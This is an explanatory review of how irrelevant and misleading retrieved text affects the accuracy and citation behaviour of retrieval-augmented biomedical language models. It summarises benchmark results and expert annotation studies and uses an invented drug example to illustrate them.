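# How irrelevant and misleading retrieved text affects biomedical language models

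## What is a retrieval-augmented biomedical model, and what would make it robust?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, extra text to work from. Before the model answers a question, a search program picks the documents in a collection that most resemble the question and puts them in the model's prompt. Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced the method in 2020. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* that language models make plausible but false statements, and that their training data may lack the latest clinical guidelines. Putting the current guideline in the prompt should help with both problems.

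The weak point is the search. Text can resemble a question closely without helping anyone to answer it, and it can also be wrong.

### From the question to the prompt

The system searches a collection of documents called its corpus. Xiong and colleagues built one from PubMed (the US National Library of Medicine's database of biomedical papers, with 23.9 million abstracts), 18 medical textbooks, the clinical reference articles of StatPearls, and Wikipedia. They cut the documents into 54.2 million snippets. Some corpora are less selective. For example, in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) also searched Yahoo Answers, where members of the public answer one another's questions.

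Suppose a doctor asks, "A 70-year-old man with severe kidney disease is starting corbetine for high blood pressure. What daily dose should he take?" The options are 5, 10, 20 and 40 mg, and the right answer is 5 mg. (Both the example and the drug are invented.) The retriever ranks every item in the corpus by its similarity to the question. Xiong and colleagues give the retriever only the question, not the answer options, because real medical questions don't come with options.

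BM25, a long-established method, scores similarity by adding up the words that a question and a document share. Rare words get more weight, so "corbetine" counts for a great deal and "man" for almost nothing. Each repetition of a word adds less to the score, and long documents are penalized. Because BM25 only matches words, an article that says "renal impairment" gets no credit for matching the meaning of "kidney disease" in a doctor's question.

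MedCPT, a retriever built at the National Library of Medicine (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2023), is designed to capture meaning. One neural network turns the question into a long list of numbers, and a partner network does the same for the title and abstract of each article. The score is the inner product of the two lists, calculated by multiplying the numbers position by position and adding up the results. Jin and colleagues trained the two networks on 255 million matches between a PubMed search and an article that the searcher clicked on. Training raises the clicked article's score relative to the other articles in the same batch, so different wordings of one idea end up with similar lists, but so do different things of the same kind. For example, Jin and colleagues report that a search for the gene MAP3K3 also brings up articles that mention only MAP3K7. A doctor who asks about corbetine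 could likewise get an article on a sister drug.

Some systems run both retrievers and merge the rankings, usually with reciprocal rank fusion, which gives a document 1/(60 + r) points for each list where it appears at rank r. A document ranked first in one list and third in the other scores 1/61 + 1/63, or about 0.032. That is nearly twice the score of a document ranked first in one list and missing from the other.

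The model receives only the k highest-ranked passages, called the top-k. Nourbakhsh and colleagues used five, and Xiong and colleagues used 32. The number matters because a plain top-k retriever ranks passages only relative to each other, so it returns k passages even if the corpus holds nothing useful. The system then joins the passages, adds the question after them and sends the combined text to the model. To find out what the passages contributed, researchers put the same questions to the same model without them, a comparison called the no-retrieval baseline.

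### Four passages about one drug

Say that k is four, and that the retriever returns these passages for the corbetine question:

- "In patients with severe kidney disease, start corbetine at 5 mg a day, because the kidneys clear the drug."
- "Men over 70 with severe kidney disease recovered more slowly after hip replacement."
- "Children aged 6 to 12 with healthy kidneys tolerated corbetine well at 10 mg a day."
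- "Kidney disease has no effect on corbetine dosing, and all adults should take 20 mg a day."

The dosing advice for kidney patients is the relevant passage because it supports the right answer. The hip-replacement finding is an irrelevant passage because it supports no part of that answer, and it was retrieved only because of shared words. The result in children is also irrelevant, although it concerns the right drug and may be true. It is harder to handle than the hip-replacement finding because it mentions 10 mg, which is one of the answer options. A model that overlooks the words "children" and "healthy kidneys" will treat it as support for that dose. The claim that all adults should take 20 mg is a misleading passage because it supports a wrong answer. Irrelevant and misleading passages together make up the retrieval noise.

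A misleading passage isn't necessarily false. An old guideline may have been correct when it was written and still support a dose that doctors have since abandoned. A false statement can also be merely irrelevant, as one about the price of corbetine would be to this question. Whether a passage is relevant or misleading depends on the question, so the trial in children would help answer a paediatrician's question.

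Researchers define these categories differently. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, count a passage as relevant if it supports, at least in part, one of the statements that a correct answer must contain, and as irrelevant otherwise. Under that rule, the false 20 mg claim and the passage about hip replacements are both irrelevant. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, a study outside medicine, list several other usages. One group used "noise" to mean documents on the right topic that lack the answer, another tested models on sets of wholly irrelevant documents, and a third used real misinformation from Reddit.

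Studies also differ in where the noise comes from. Some experimenters write or insert the bad passages themselves, so they know exactly what is wrong with each prompt. Others, including Cao and colleagues, use whatever an ordinary retriever returns. This is closer to what a user would see, but the results mix good and bad passages, so it is harder to tell which ones changed an answer.

### Evidence to read, examples to copy

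The retrieved text discussed so far serves as evidence, but biomedical systems also retrieve solved examples of the task. *Benchmarking retrieval-augmented large language models in biomedical NLP* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) introduces BioRAB, a benchmark built mostly around retrieving such examples.

In relation extraction, for example, the model turns a sentence into a structured record. From "She developed a rash two days after her first dose of corbetine", it should produce the triple (corbetine, effect, rash). The corpus here is a set of training sentences, each stored with a human annotator's answer. The retriever finds a similar sentence, perhaps one about a patient who became dizzy on another drug, and puts it in the prompt along with its triple. Classification works the same way. To decide whether a sentence describes an adverse drug event, for instance, the model gets similar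 sentences labeled "true" or "false".

The example of the dizzy patient shows the model the form of the triple and where the annotators ended the description of an effect, though it contains no facts about corbetine. Ordinary PubMed text has no labels and so cannot show this pattern, which is why Li and colleagues doubt its use for such tasks. When the retrieved text is a labelled example, the counterpart of a misleading passage is a wrong label, such as (other drug, dosage, dizziness). A mislabelled example may still help, because the layout of the triple is right even where the content is wrong. A false statement about a dose has no such benefit, so results from one kind of retrieval need a new test before they are applied to the other.

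### The question sets and the scores

Most studies of medical RAG use the same few question sets. Xiong and colleagues combined five of them into a benchmark called MIRAGE, which has 7,663 questions. *TriageRAG* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) uses all five and adds MedXpertQA, which is newer and harder.

| Question set | Content | Answer options | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Patient cases in the style of the US medical licensing exam | 4 | 1,273 |
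| MedMCQA | Indian medical entrance exams | 4 | 4,183 |
| Medical MMLU | Medical subjects, such as anatomy and genetics, from a broad exam benchmark | 4 | 1,089 |
| PubMedQA | Research questions tied to PubMed abstracts | yes, no, maybe | 500 |
| BioASQ | Expert questions on the biomedical literature | yes, no | 618 |
| MedXpertQA | Expert-level medical questions (text only) | up to 10 | 2,450 |

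PubMedQA and BioASQ are based on the research literature, so a system that searches PubMed has a fair chance of finding closely related papers. Xiong and colleagues note that helpful text may be harder to retrieve for the exam questions. The original PubMedQA includes the relevant text, but Xiong and colleagues removed it so that the retriever would have to find it.

Studies can also use the same benchmark name for different tests. Nourbakhsh and colleagues sampled 1,000 questions from MedMCQA and about 600 from medical MMLU. Their version of BioASQ has 80 questions that call for a written summary instead of a yes or no answer.

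Accuracy, the percentage of right answers, is the usual measure for multiple-choice questions. How good a score is depends on the number of options, because random guessing gets 25% on MedQA, 50% on BioASQ and about 10% on a ten-option question. Scores also vary by chance. Xiong and colleagues report an error margin of about 1.3 percentage points for a typical MedQA score and about 2 points for one on PubMedQA, which has far fewer questions.

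Relation extraction needs another measure, since a model can return too many triples or too few. Suppose a text contains ten true triples and the model returns eight, six of them correct. Precision, the share of its output that is correct, is 6/8 or 75%, and recall, the share of the true triples that it found, is 6/10 or 60%. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), which gives 67% here. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a model with perfect precision and 10% recall would score only 18%. Li and colleagues count a triple as correct only if the relation and both of the things it connects are correct. They mostly report "micro" F1, which pools all the decisions before computing the score, and for some tasks "macro" F1, which averages the scores of the separate classes. When every item has exactly one label and the model gives exactly one answer, micro F1 equals accuracy.

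### Counting what retrieval gains and loses

Cao and colleagues start from Yoran and colleagues' definition of robustness, which requires that relevant text improve a model's performance and that irrelevant text not hurt it. A single accuracy figure cannot test both requirements because it combines gains and losses. Testing both requires comparing the model's answers to each question with and without retrieval, and counting how many changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong.

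Here is an invented case. A model answers 100 questions, first without retrieval and then with it.

| | Right with retrieval | Wrong with retrieval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without retrieval | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Wrong without retrieval | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

Accuracy rises from 70% to 72% because retrieval corrected 12 answers and spoiled 10. Reporting only the two accuracy figures would suggest a small success and leave out the ten new errors, all on questions the model could answer unaided. The two-point gain doesn't help a doctor who relied on one of those ten answers. It is also weak evidence that retrieval improves accuracy, since 22 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 12 to 10 about 83% of the time.

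*Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) reports similar real counts for three question sets. On MedQA, accuracy rose from 72.2% to 74.6%, with 23 questions gained and 17 lost. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it fell from 80.8% to 79.4%, with 11 gained and 13 lost. The benefit was large on MedXpertQA, where accuracy rose from 14.8% to 26.0%, with 66 gained and 13 lost. The percentages imply that only about 70 MedXpertQA answers were right before retrieval, so retrieval overturned nearly one in five of them. Some of those 70 were surely lucky guesses, though, which are easily lost whatever the prompt contains.

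The count works equally well for comparing two versions of a retriever. *Evaluating Biomedical Reranking for LLM-Based Question Answering over Longitudinal Clinical Notes* (2026) tested the addition of a second ranking step, in which a slower MedCPT network reorders the candidates before the model receives the best of them. The step changed 123 answers from wrong to right and 85 from right to wrong, a net gain of 38 from 208 changed answers. Some of these changes may reflect inconsistent grading, because the answers went through two judging runs.

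Researchers turn the count into a score in several ways, which give very different impressions of the same result. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026), a study of general-knowledge questions, reports the percentage of already known answers that are lost when retrieved text is added. In the invented case, that is 10 out of 70, or 14%. Cao and colleagues use the no-degradation rate, which is the share of all questions on which the model does at least as well with retrieval as without. The same ten losses give a rate of 90%. They acknowledge that a model that is always wrong would score 100%, because retrieval can't make its answers worse, so they also report robustness multiplied by average performance. They further expect that extra documents should not make a robust model's answers worse and that the order of the documents should not matter.

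Counting the answers gained and lost after retrieval shows how many changed, but not why. Random variation is the easiest cause to exclude. Xiong and colleagues and Nourbakhsh and colleagues both ran their models on settings that favour the most likely output, so the same prompt should give the same answer. It is harder to tell whether the retriever failed to find the evidence or the model failed to use it. Varshney and Yadav separate the two by testing a model with and without passages and recording whether the passages included the evidence. They classify a question as "known" whenever the model reliably answers it without passages, even if it gets the question wrong after retrieval, so answers spoiled by retrieval need to be counted separately.

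## How much of the retrieved text is irrelevant, and do models use it anyway?

In an expert study by Kim and colleagues, about 78% of the passages that a medical retriever returned were irrelevant. The models picked relevant passages more often than chance, but more than half of the retrieved passages they cited were still irrelevant. Answer scores alone could not have shown this, because a model can answer correctly from what it learned in training without using the documents in its prompt, as Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge about their own results.

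### How the experts judged each stage

Kim and colleagues tested two models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, on 100 questions that patients had asked on an online consultation platform and 100 case questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model answered every question in free text, once with retrieval and once without, for a total of 800 answers. The retriever, MedCPT, supplied 16 passages per question from PubMed, Wikipedia, StatPearls, medical textbooks and a collection of clinical guidelines.

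Each question came with a list of statements that a correct answer must contain, about ten per question and 1,925 in all. For the corbetine question, one of them would be that patients with severe kidney disease should take 5 mg. Human annotators had already picked out the statements for the patient questions, and GPT-4o extracted those for the exam questions from the published explanations.

Eighteen medical experts then made 80,502 judgments:

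- **Retrieval (30,800 judgments).** The experts compared every passage with every essential statement for its question. Partial support was enough to make a passage relevant, even if the reader still had to add an assumption or some outside knowledge.
- **Selection (26,032).** They matched the references in each answer to the 16 passages, using titles, sources and content, to establish which passages the model had cited.
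- **Factuality (15,970).** They marked each statement in the answers as true or false.
- **Completeness (7,700).** They checked whether each answer covered each essential statement.

Two experts independently judged a sample of items, and Kim and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha is 1 − D/E, where D is the observed disagreement and E is the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.93 for selection, 0.76 for retrieval and 0.74 for completeness, but only 0.51 for factuality.

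The experts agreed more often than an alpha of 0.51 might suggest. If nine in ten statements are true, that alpha means they disagreed on about 9% of statements, compared with 18% for two people labelling at random in the same proportions. But 9% is still large next to the effects of retrieval on factuality, most of which are under two percentage points. Kim and colleagues reply that each expert graded all four answers to a question, so a strict grader was equally strict with and without retrieval. This keeps differences in strictness between graders from skewing the comparison, but individual graders may still have been inconsistent.

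### What the search returned

| | Patient questions | Exam questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages that were relevant | 28% | 15% | 22% |
| Questions with no relevant passage | 25% | 37% | 31% |
| Essential statements that the passages supported | 40% | 26% | 33% |

On average, a model received three or four relevant passages and twelve or thirteen irrelevant ones per question. For nearly a third of the questions, it received nothing relevant. The top-ranked passages were little better than the rest, with the first passage irrelevant for 63% of the patient questions and 82% of the exam questions. Kim and colleagues attribute the poor results on exam questions to the questions' length, since a full medical history and list of symptoms give the retriever many details to match that are irrelevant to the answer.

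The share of passages counted as relevant, 22%, depends on the definition of relevance. Counting partial support raises it, and requiring support for an essential statement lowers it, because a passage can be accurate, on topic and useful as background without supporting any of those statements. The irrelevant 78% also includes passages that contradict an essential statement. Kim and colleagues did not count these separately, so the study gives no rate for misleading passages.

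How much of the retrieved text is irrelevant also depends on the retriever. *RAG-X* (Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang, 2026) compared four retrievers on three medical question sets, counting how often the top three passages contained the answer. MedCPT on its own came last on all three sets. On questions about genetic conditions, it found the answer 39% of the time, against 77% for BM25. Kim and colleagues might therefore have retrieved more relevant passages with a different retriever, but when they tested two alternatives, including BM25, on multiple-choice questions, accuracy did not consistently improve.

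### What the models cited

On average, GPT-4o cited 4.4 of the 16 passages per question, of which 1.8 were relevant and 2.6 irrelevant. Llama cited 2.8, of which 1.2 were relevant and 1.6 irrelevant. Precision, the share of cited passages that were relevant, was 41% for GPT-4o and 43% for Llama.

A model that cited passages at random would have a precision of about 22%, the share of relevant passages in the prompt. Both models did nearly twice as well. Relying on the retriever's ranking doesn't explain the difference, because always citing the first passage would have given a precision of only about 28%. The averages imply that GPT-4o cited about half of the relevant passages and a fifth of the irrelevant ones. It could tell them apart to some extent, but most of its citations were still irrelevant because the prompt contained so many more irrelevant passages.

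Some of these citations were almost unavoidable, because 31% of questions had no relevant passage, and any retrieved passage a model cited on them was irrelevant. A model that cited equally often on every question could not exceed 69% precision. It could have done better by citing nothing on the questions with no relevant passage.

GPT-4o cited 49% of the relevant passages (its recall), and Llama cited 28%. Llama's figure is uncertain because Kim and colleagues also give it as 34%, which matches the average of 1.2 citations out of 3.5 relevant passages. The retrieved passages supported only 33% of essential statements, and that share fell by nearly ten percentage points when Kim and colleagues counted only the passages that the model cited.

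The models also cited sources that were not among the 16 passages. These made up 10% of GPT-4o's references and 38% of Llama's. Kim and colleagues searched for these outside sources online and could not confirm 13% of GPT-4o's and 77% of Llama's. Many of the unconfirmed sources had invented titles or authors.

Citations are an imperfect measure of whether a model used a passage. A model can take a dose from a passage without citing it, or cite a passage for something it would have written anyway. The precision figures therefore show which passages the models presented as evidence. Measuring how the passages affected the answers requires a separate comparison.

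### What happened to the answers

Every measure of answer quality fell when Kim and colleagues added retrieval. The table gives the change in percentage points.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with no false statement | −6.0 | −1.0 |
| Statements that were true | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Answers that covered every essential statement | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Essential statements covered | −0.4 | −5.4 |

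The largest drop, GPT-4o's, is a net loss of 12 answers on 200 questions, from 136 free of errors without retrieval to 124 with it. Llama's one-point drop is a net loss of two answers, which could easily be chance. The models' outputs were also partly random, and Kim and colleagues reran some prompts until the citations were in the right format, so a second run would give somewhat different counts. The safest reading is that this standard form of retrieval brought no overall benefit on these questions and probably did some harm, though it is hard to say how much.

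Kim and colleagues also looked at individual answers that became less accurate with retrieval. Without retrieval, GPT-4o correctly classified a prolactin level of 28 ng/mL as normal. With retrieval, it classified the level as abnormal, apparently because a passage gave an upper limit of 25 ng/mL that did not apply to the case. When asked for the safest single dose of Advil, it answered 400 mg, which recurred in the retrieved studies because it was their standard dose. These passages were misleading for the questions asked, although their figures may have been right in their original context.

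In other cases the passages changed how the models interpreted the question. A patient asked, "How long does this year's flu usually last?" Both models gave the length of the illness without retrieval, but gave the length of the flu season when the prompt included passages about past epidemics. When another patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious between people, the retriever returned text about the comic-book villain Poison Ivy and a 1992 film of the same name, and Llama described the character. Kim and colleagues picked these cases from answers that had got worse, so they illustrate how retrieval can do harm but not how often each kind of harm occurs.

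### Did the irrelevant passages cause the errors?

Kim and colleagues sorted the models' statements by the kind of source that each one cited, and then compared how many were true.

| Source cited | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant passage | 97.1% true | 93.8% true |
| Irrelevant passage | 95.2% | 85.5% |
| Source not among the passages | 96.4% | 85.0% |

Llama's error rate rose from 6.2% when it cited a relevant passage to 14.5% when it cited an irrelevant one. GPT-4o's rose from 2.9% to 4.8%. GPT-4o, the larger model, therefore seems less sensitive to irrelevant passages, even though it cited more of them.

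These differences are correlations, because nobody assigned the passages at random. A rare disease, for instance, could cause both a poor search and a wrong answer, and the model might have made the same mistake without the retrieved text. Llama's third figure makes this more plausible, because its statements were true about 85% of the time whether it cited an irrelevant passage or a source of its own. That may be its usual accuracy on points where it lacks good evidence.

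Comparing the same statements with and without retrieval would hold difficulty constant. This is possible for completeness, because the list of essential statements stays the same, but not for factuality, because an answer written without retrieval contains different statements and cites no passages. Kim and colleagues divided the list of essential statements by what had happened to the supporting evidence, and checked how many statements each model covered.

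| Evidence for the essential statement | GPT-4o, without → with retrieval | Llama-3.1-8B, without → with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 68.2% → 71.7% | 50.5% → 56.9% |
| Retrieved but not cited | 65.3% → 60.6% | 57.2% → 56.0% |
| Not retrieved | 64.2% → 62.1% | 51.3% → 44.8% |

Difficulty does vary, since GPT-4o covered slightly fewer of the statements in the bottom row even without retrieval. But difficulty can't explain why, when the search found no support for a statement, Llama covered it 6.5 points less often than it had without retrieval. Llama could evidently produce some of these statements from memory, but left them out once its prompt contained 16 passages about other things.

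The bottom row is the most trustworthy because it depends only on the search, while the other two depend partly on the answer. A statement the model leaves out needs no supporting citation, so omissions tend to collect in the "not cited" row. This makes retrieval look worse in that row and makes the "cited" row look better than it should.

Even the bottom row doesn't isolate the effect of irrelevant text. A passage that fails to support one essential statement may support another for the same question, and the model may have covered that one in its answer instead. The 16 passages also made the prompt much longer. To separate these effects, researchers have to add irrelevant passages and keep everything else the same.

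### Correct answers without the evidence

Sivakumar and colleagues studied the link between search and answer with automatic checks instead of experts. In their case study, Llama-3.1-8B answered 59 questions about US guidelines on preventive care, using three passages per question from the 11 guideline documents. One check was whether any passage contained the correct answer, judged by shared words or similar meaning. In the other, a second language model scored how closely the reply kept to the passages. The results below are converted from percentages to numbers of questions, with the study's name for each group in quotation marks.

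| | Reply kept to the passages | Reply did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages contained the answer | 29 ("effective use") | 5 ("information blindness") | 34 |
| Passages did not | 20 ("lucky guess") | 5 ("correct rejection") | 25 |
| Total | 49 | 10 | 59 |

The system answered 71% of the questions correctly, or about 42, but the retrieved passages contained the answer to only 34. At least eight correct answers must have come from elsewhere, presumably the model's training, so accuracy alone overstates how much the search helped.

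The name "lucky guess" is misleading, though. Sivakumar and colleagues define the group as correct replies, but they sorted replies by whether they kept to the passages, without checking whether they were correct. The two groups that kept to the passages total 49 replies, seven more than the system got right, so at least seven of those replies were wrong. It is also odd that 20 replies kept to passages that did not contain the answer. The automatic matching may have missed evidence that was worded differently, the judging model may have wrongly marked replies as keeping to the passages, or Llama may have taken a wrong answer from an irrelevant passage. Only the last would be an effect of retrieval noise, and the published figures are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

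Retrieval still helped a great deal here. Without it, Llama answered only 35% of the questions correctly. But the conditions were unusually favourable, because the corpus consisted of the documents the questions were about. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, had the retriever search tens of millions of passages, and no single document was sure to answer a given question.

*Iterative Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering* (2026) gives a rough breakdown of where errors begin. The system in that study searches images of document pages, filters the results and can then search again with a revised query. One rater assigned a main cause to each of its errors on MedQA. In 36% of them, no relevant page was among the top 100 results. In another 20%, the filter had removed a relevant page, and in 15%, a revised query had gone off topic. In the remaining 30%, the model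 had a relevant page but reasoned from it incorrectly. By this count, roughly 70% of the errors began before the model had suitable evidence. These shares are approximate because they come from a single rater and depend on another language model's labels of which pages were relevant.

### Do the cited sources support what the model writes?

Kim and colleagues asked whether a cited passage helped with the question. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, built SourceCheckup, an automated check of whether the sources a model cites support its statements. GPT-4 wrote 1,200 questions, each based on a page from the Mayo Clinic's site for patients, the doctors' reference UpToDate, or Reddit's forum AskDocs. The models under test answered the questions and listed their sources. GPT-4 then split each answer into single statements and compared each statement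 with the text of every source listed for that answer. A statement passed if at least one source supported it.

To check GPT-4's judgments, Wu and colleagues had three doctors label 284 pairs of statements and sources. GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' majority view on 88% of the pairs, while the doctors agreed with one another on 85% on average.

The best system was GPT-4 with Bing search, a form of RAG that uses the web as its corpus. Nearly all of its links worked, and its sources supported 69% of its statements, but only 54% of its answers were fully supported. Doctors reviewed 110 of the statement-source pairs that the check had marked as unsupported and agreed on 105. Without web search, GPT-4's sources supported 42% of its statements and fully supported 23% of its answers, and about three in ten of its links didn't work.

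Part of the shortfall came from answers without sources. GPT-4 with Bing cited none in more than 20% of its answers, although it was prompted to, and these answers could not count as fully supported. At least two-thirds of the answers that cited sources must have been fully supported. The kind of question mattered more. Close to 80% of answers to the Mayo Clinic questions were fully supported, against about 30% for the Reddit questions, which were more open-ended and often needed several sources.

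*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the later version of the study, covered seven models and 800 questions. GPT-4o with web search did no better than GPT-4 had. About 30% of GPT-4o's statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported. Newer models may cite more carefully, but higher accuracy doesn't guarantee it. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, GPT-5 scored above the average of senior residents on a postgraduate orthopaedics exam, but a third of its references were invented or misrepresented, in right and wrong answers alike.

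In the 2024 study, 4% of the pages that GPT-4 cited with Bing supported none of its statements, whereas Kim and colleagues found that 59% of the retrieved passages that GPT-4o cited were irrelevant. The two studies used different search engines, models and tests. SourceCheckup compares a source with what the model wrote, while Kim and colleagues compared it with what a good answer needs. Suppose that a model, asked about the 70-year-old with kidney disease, writes that children tolerated 10 mg of corbetine well and cites the trial in children. The statement is true and would pass SourceCheckup because the source supports it. Kim and colleagues would count the statement as factual but the passage as irrelevant. Such cases may explain why 95% of GPT-4o's statements that cited irrelevant passages were true.

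## Does retrieval raise or lower accuracy on ordinary medical questions?

Retrieval greatly improves accuracy on questions about published research, as long as the system searches PubMed. On medical exam questions, it usually changes accuracy by only a few percentage points, and it lowers accuracy nearly as often as it raises it. Much of the apparent disagreement between studies of medical RAG comes from their different mixes of these two kinds of question.

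### Where the gains in MIRAGE came from

Xiong and colleagues made an influential early case for retrieval with their MIRAGE benchmark. They tested six models current in 2023: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the open models Mixtral and Llama 2, and two with extra medical training, MEDITRON and PMC-LLaMA. Each model reasoned step by step before answering, once without retrieved text and once with 32 snippets from the combined corpus.

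Every model's average score rose with retrieval, by between 1% and 18% in relative terms. GPT-3.5 gained 18%, going from 60.7% to 71.6% (10.9 percentage points), which is close to the 73.4% that GPT-4 scored without retrieval. The table separates the three exam sets (MedQA, MedMCQA and medical MMLU) from the two research sets (PubMedQA and BioASQ) and gives the average change in percentage points.

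| Model | Exam sets | Research sets | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −2.2 | +19.6 | +6.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | +2.3 | +23.7 | +10.9 |
| Mixtral | −0.7 | +21.2 | +8.1 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | −1.8 | +10.5 | +3.1 |
| MEDITRON (70B) | +1.4 | +5.7 | +3.1 |
| PMC-LLaMA (13B) | +0.1 | +1.2 | +0.5 |

Most of the improvement came from the research questions. GPT-4's accuracy on PubMedQA rose with retrieval from 39.6%, little better than guessing among three options, to 70.6%. On MedQA, five of the six models did worse with retrieval. GPT-4 lost 3.2 points on MedMCQA, more than four times the error margin of either score.

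The overall average weights each question set equally, so the two research sets make up 40% of it, although they hold only 15% of the questions. If every question counts equally, GPT-3.5's gain shrinks from 10.9 points to 5.5, and GPT-4's from 6.5 to 0.4. Neither weighting is right for every purpose. A researcher asking what trials have found should expect results similar to those in the research column, while a student revising for an exam should expect results similar to those in the exam column.

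The three models that gained least also had the shortest prompt limits. Llama 2 and MEDITRON accept 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words), and PMC-LLaMA accepts 2,048. Thirty-two snippets of average length total about 7,000 tokens, so these models probably received far fewer than 32. Their gains may have been small because they received less evidence as well as because they were worse at using it.

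A meta-analysis comparing RAG systems with plain language models on clinical tasks also favoured retrieval, with a pooled odds ratio of 1.35 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.53). Odds are the number of successes per failure, so at this ratio a model that gets 70% of answers right unaided would get about 76% right with retrieval. But the pooled figure covers a mixture of clinical tasks and doesn't measure exam accuracy. One of the included studies tested Almanac, a GPT-4 system that searched sources including PubMed and clinical guidelines. Kim and colleagues cite that study as evidence that retrieval made free-text answers more complete, as judged by human graders. A system with sources chosen for its task may well gain more from retrieval than one that uses a general search to answer exam questions.

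### Small gains and some losses in open models

Nourbakhsh and colleagues found much less benefit from retrieval in 2026. They tested five open models released in 2024, with between 7 and 72 billion parameters, on seven question sets that call for written answers and three multiple-choice exams. The models were given text from PubMed, medical textbooks, Yahoo Answers and HealthCareMagic, a collection of patients' questions with doctors' replies. The team searched each corpus with BM25, MedCPT, a fusion of the two, and TF-IDF, a simpler word-matching method.

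The main measure for the written answers was ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the model's answer and a reference answer. The score is the F1 of that overlap. It is a poor guide to medical accuracy. If the reference answer were "Start corbetine at 5 mg a day", the answer "Start corbetine at 20 mg a day" would score 86 out of 100 despite the wrong dose, because six of its seven words match.

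The largest average gain was 1.2 points, for Llama-3.1-8B with PubMed, which went from 13.1 to 14.2. Most of that came from the BioASQ questions, where its score rose from 21.7 to 27.4. Llama-3.1-70B gained more on BioASQ, from 21.9 to 29.0, but lost an average of 0.7 points on the other six sets. As in MIRAGE, retrieval helped most when the questions came from the literature that the system searched. When Llama-3.1-8B received text from Yahoo Answers or HealthCareMagic instead, its BioASQ score fell below the no-retrieval baseline. This test has only 80 BioASQ questions, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

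Even these small gains are probably overstated. Nourbakhsh and colleagues describe the scores for each corpus as averages over the retrieval methods, but each is higher than the best single retriever's score on the same corpus, which is impossible for an average. The scores are consistent with choosing the best retriever separately for each question set. In the breakdown by retriever, Llama-3.1-8B averages between 12.8 and 13.2, so it gained almost nothing over its baseline of 13.1.

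The multiple-choice scores show the same discrepancy, so the table includes both versions. All figures are average percent accuracy on MedQA, MedMCQA and medical MMLU.

| Model | No retrieval | With retrieval: range across corpora | With retrieval: range across retrievers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 75.7 | 68.6–72.3 | 68.6–69.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3 | 79.7–81.4 | 79.4–79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.8 | 77.3–80.9 | 77.7–78.6 |
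| Llama-3.1-70B | 86.4 | 82.3–86.9 | 81.9–84.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85.6 | 84.0–84.9 | 83.1–83.6 |

Retrieval lowered the accuracy of all three small models with every corpus. Mistral-7B lost three to seven points. Llama-3.1-70B lost about four points with HealthCareMagic, although Nourbakhsh and colleagues describe the two large models as stable to within one or two points.

These results contradict MIRAGE less than it seems from the headline figures. The multiple-choice part of the study leaves out PubMedQA and BioASQ's yes/no questions, the two sets that produced most of the gains in MIRAGE. On the exam sets used in both studies, Xiong and colleagues also found changes ranging from a loss of four points to a gain of six.

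### What happens when the model gets more passages

Retrieving more snippets (a larger k) makes the system more likely to include the passage with the answer, but it also brings in more irrelevant text. Xiong and colleagues reported a log-linear relationship between accuracy and k, in which each doubling of k raises accuracy by roughly the same amount, but later results are less regular.

Kim and colleagues varied k from 1 to 32 with ordinary MedCPT retrieval. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B in percent.

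| Passages | MedQA | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | MedMCQA | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 73.8 | 62.0 | 52.8 | 13.6 |
| 1 | 65.0 | 73.0 | 55.6 | 55.2 | 13.6 |
| 2 | 65.8 | 72.2 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 16.0 |
| 4 | 65.2 | 74.6 | 58.8 | 59.2 | 12.8 |
| 8 | 65.0 | 73.6 | 58.8 | 56.0 | 16.0 |
| 16 | 66.0 | 76.4 | 58.3 | 57.8 | 16–18 |
| 32 | 63.6 | 73.8 | 64.2 | 62.0 | 16–18 |

(Kim and colleagues report the last two MedXpertQA figures in one order in a chart and in the opposite order in a table.)

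Each set has at most 500 questions, so the scores have margins of error of plus or minus three to five points, and most of the changes could be due to chance. The clearest change is on MedMCQA, where 32 passages raised accuracy by 9.2 points. Accuracy on that set was also above the no-retrieval baseline when Kim and colleagues used BM25 or a newer neural retriever, with either 16 or 32 passages. But on MedQA, five of the six combinations of retriever and number of passages scored below the baseline. No single number of passages was best for every exam.

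Standard retrieval lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on the three sets where its baseline was highest, at every number of passages tested. With one to eight passages, its score fell from 92.2% to about 90% on MedQA and from 93.0% to between 90% and 91.4% on MMLU. On the much harder MedXpertQA, it made some gains with larger numbers of passages. Kim and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and Llama on the full set of licensing-exam questions that supplied the cases for their expert study. With 16 passages, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 71.1% to 70.5% and Llama's from 49.4% to 45.8%.

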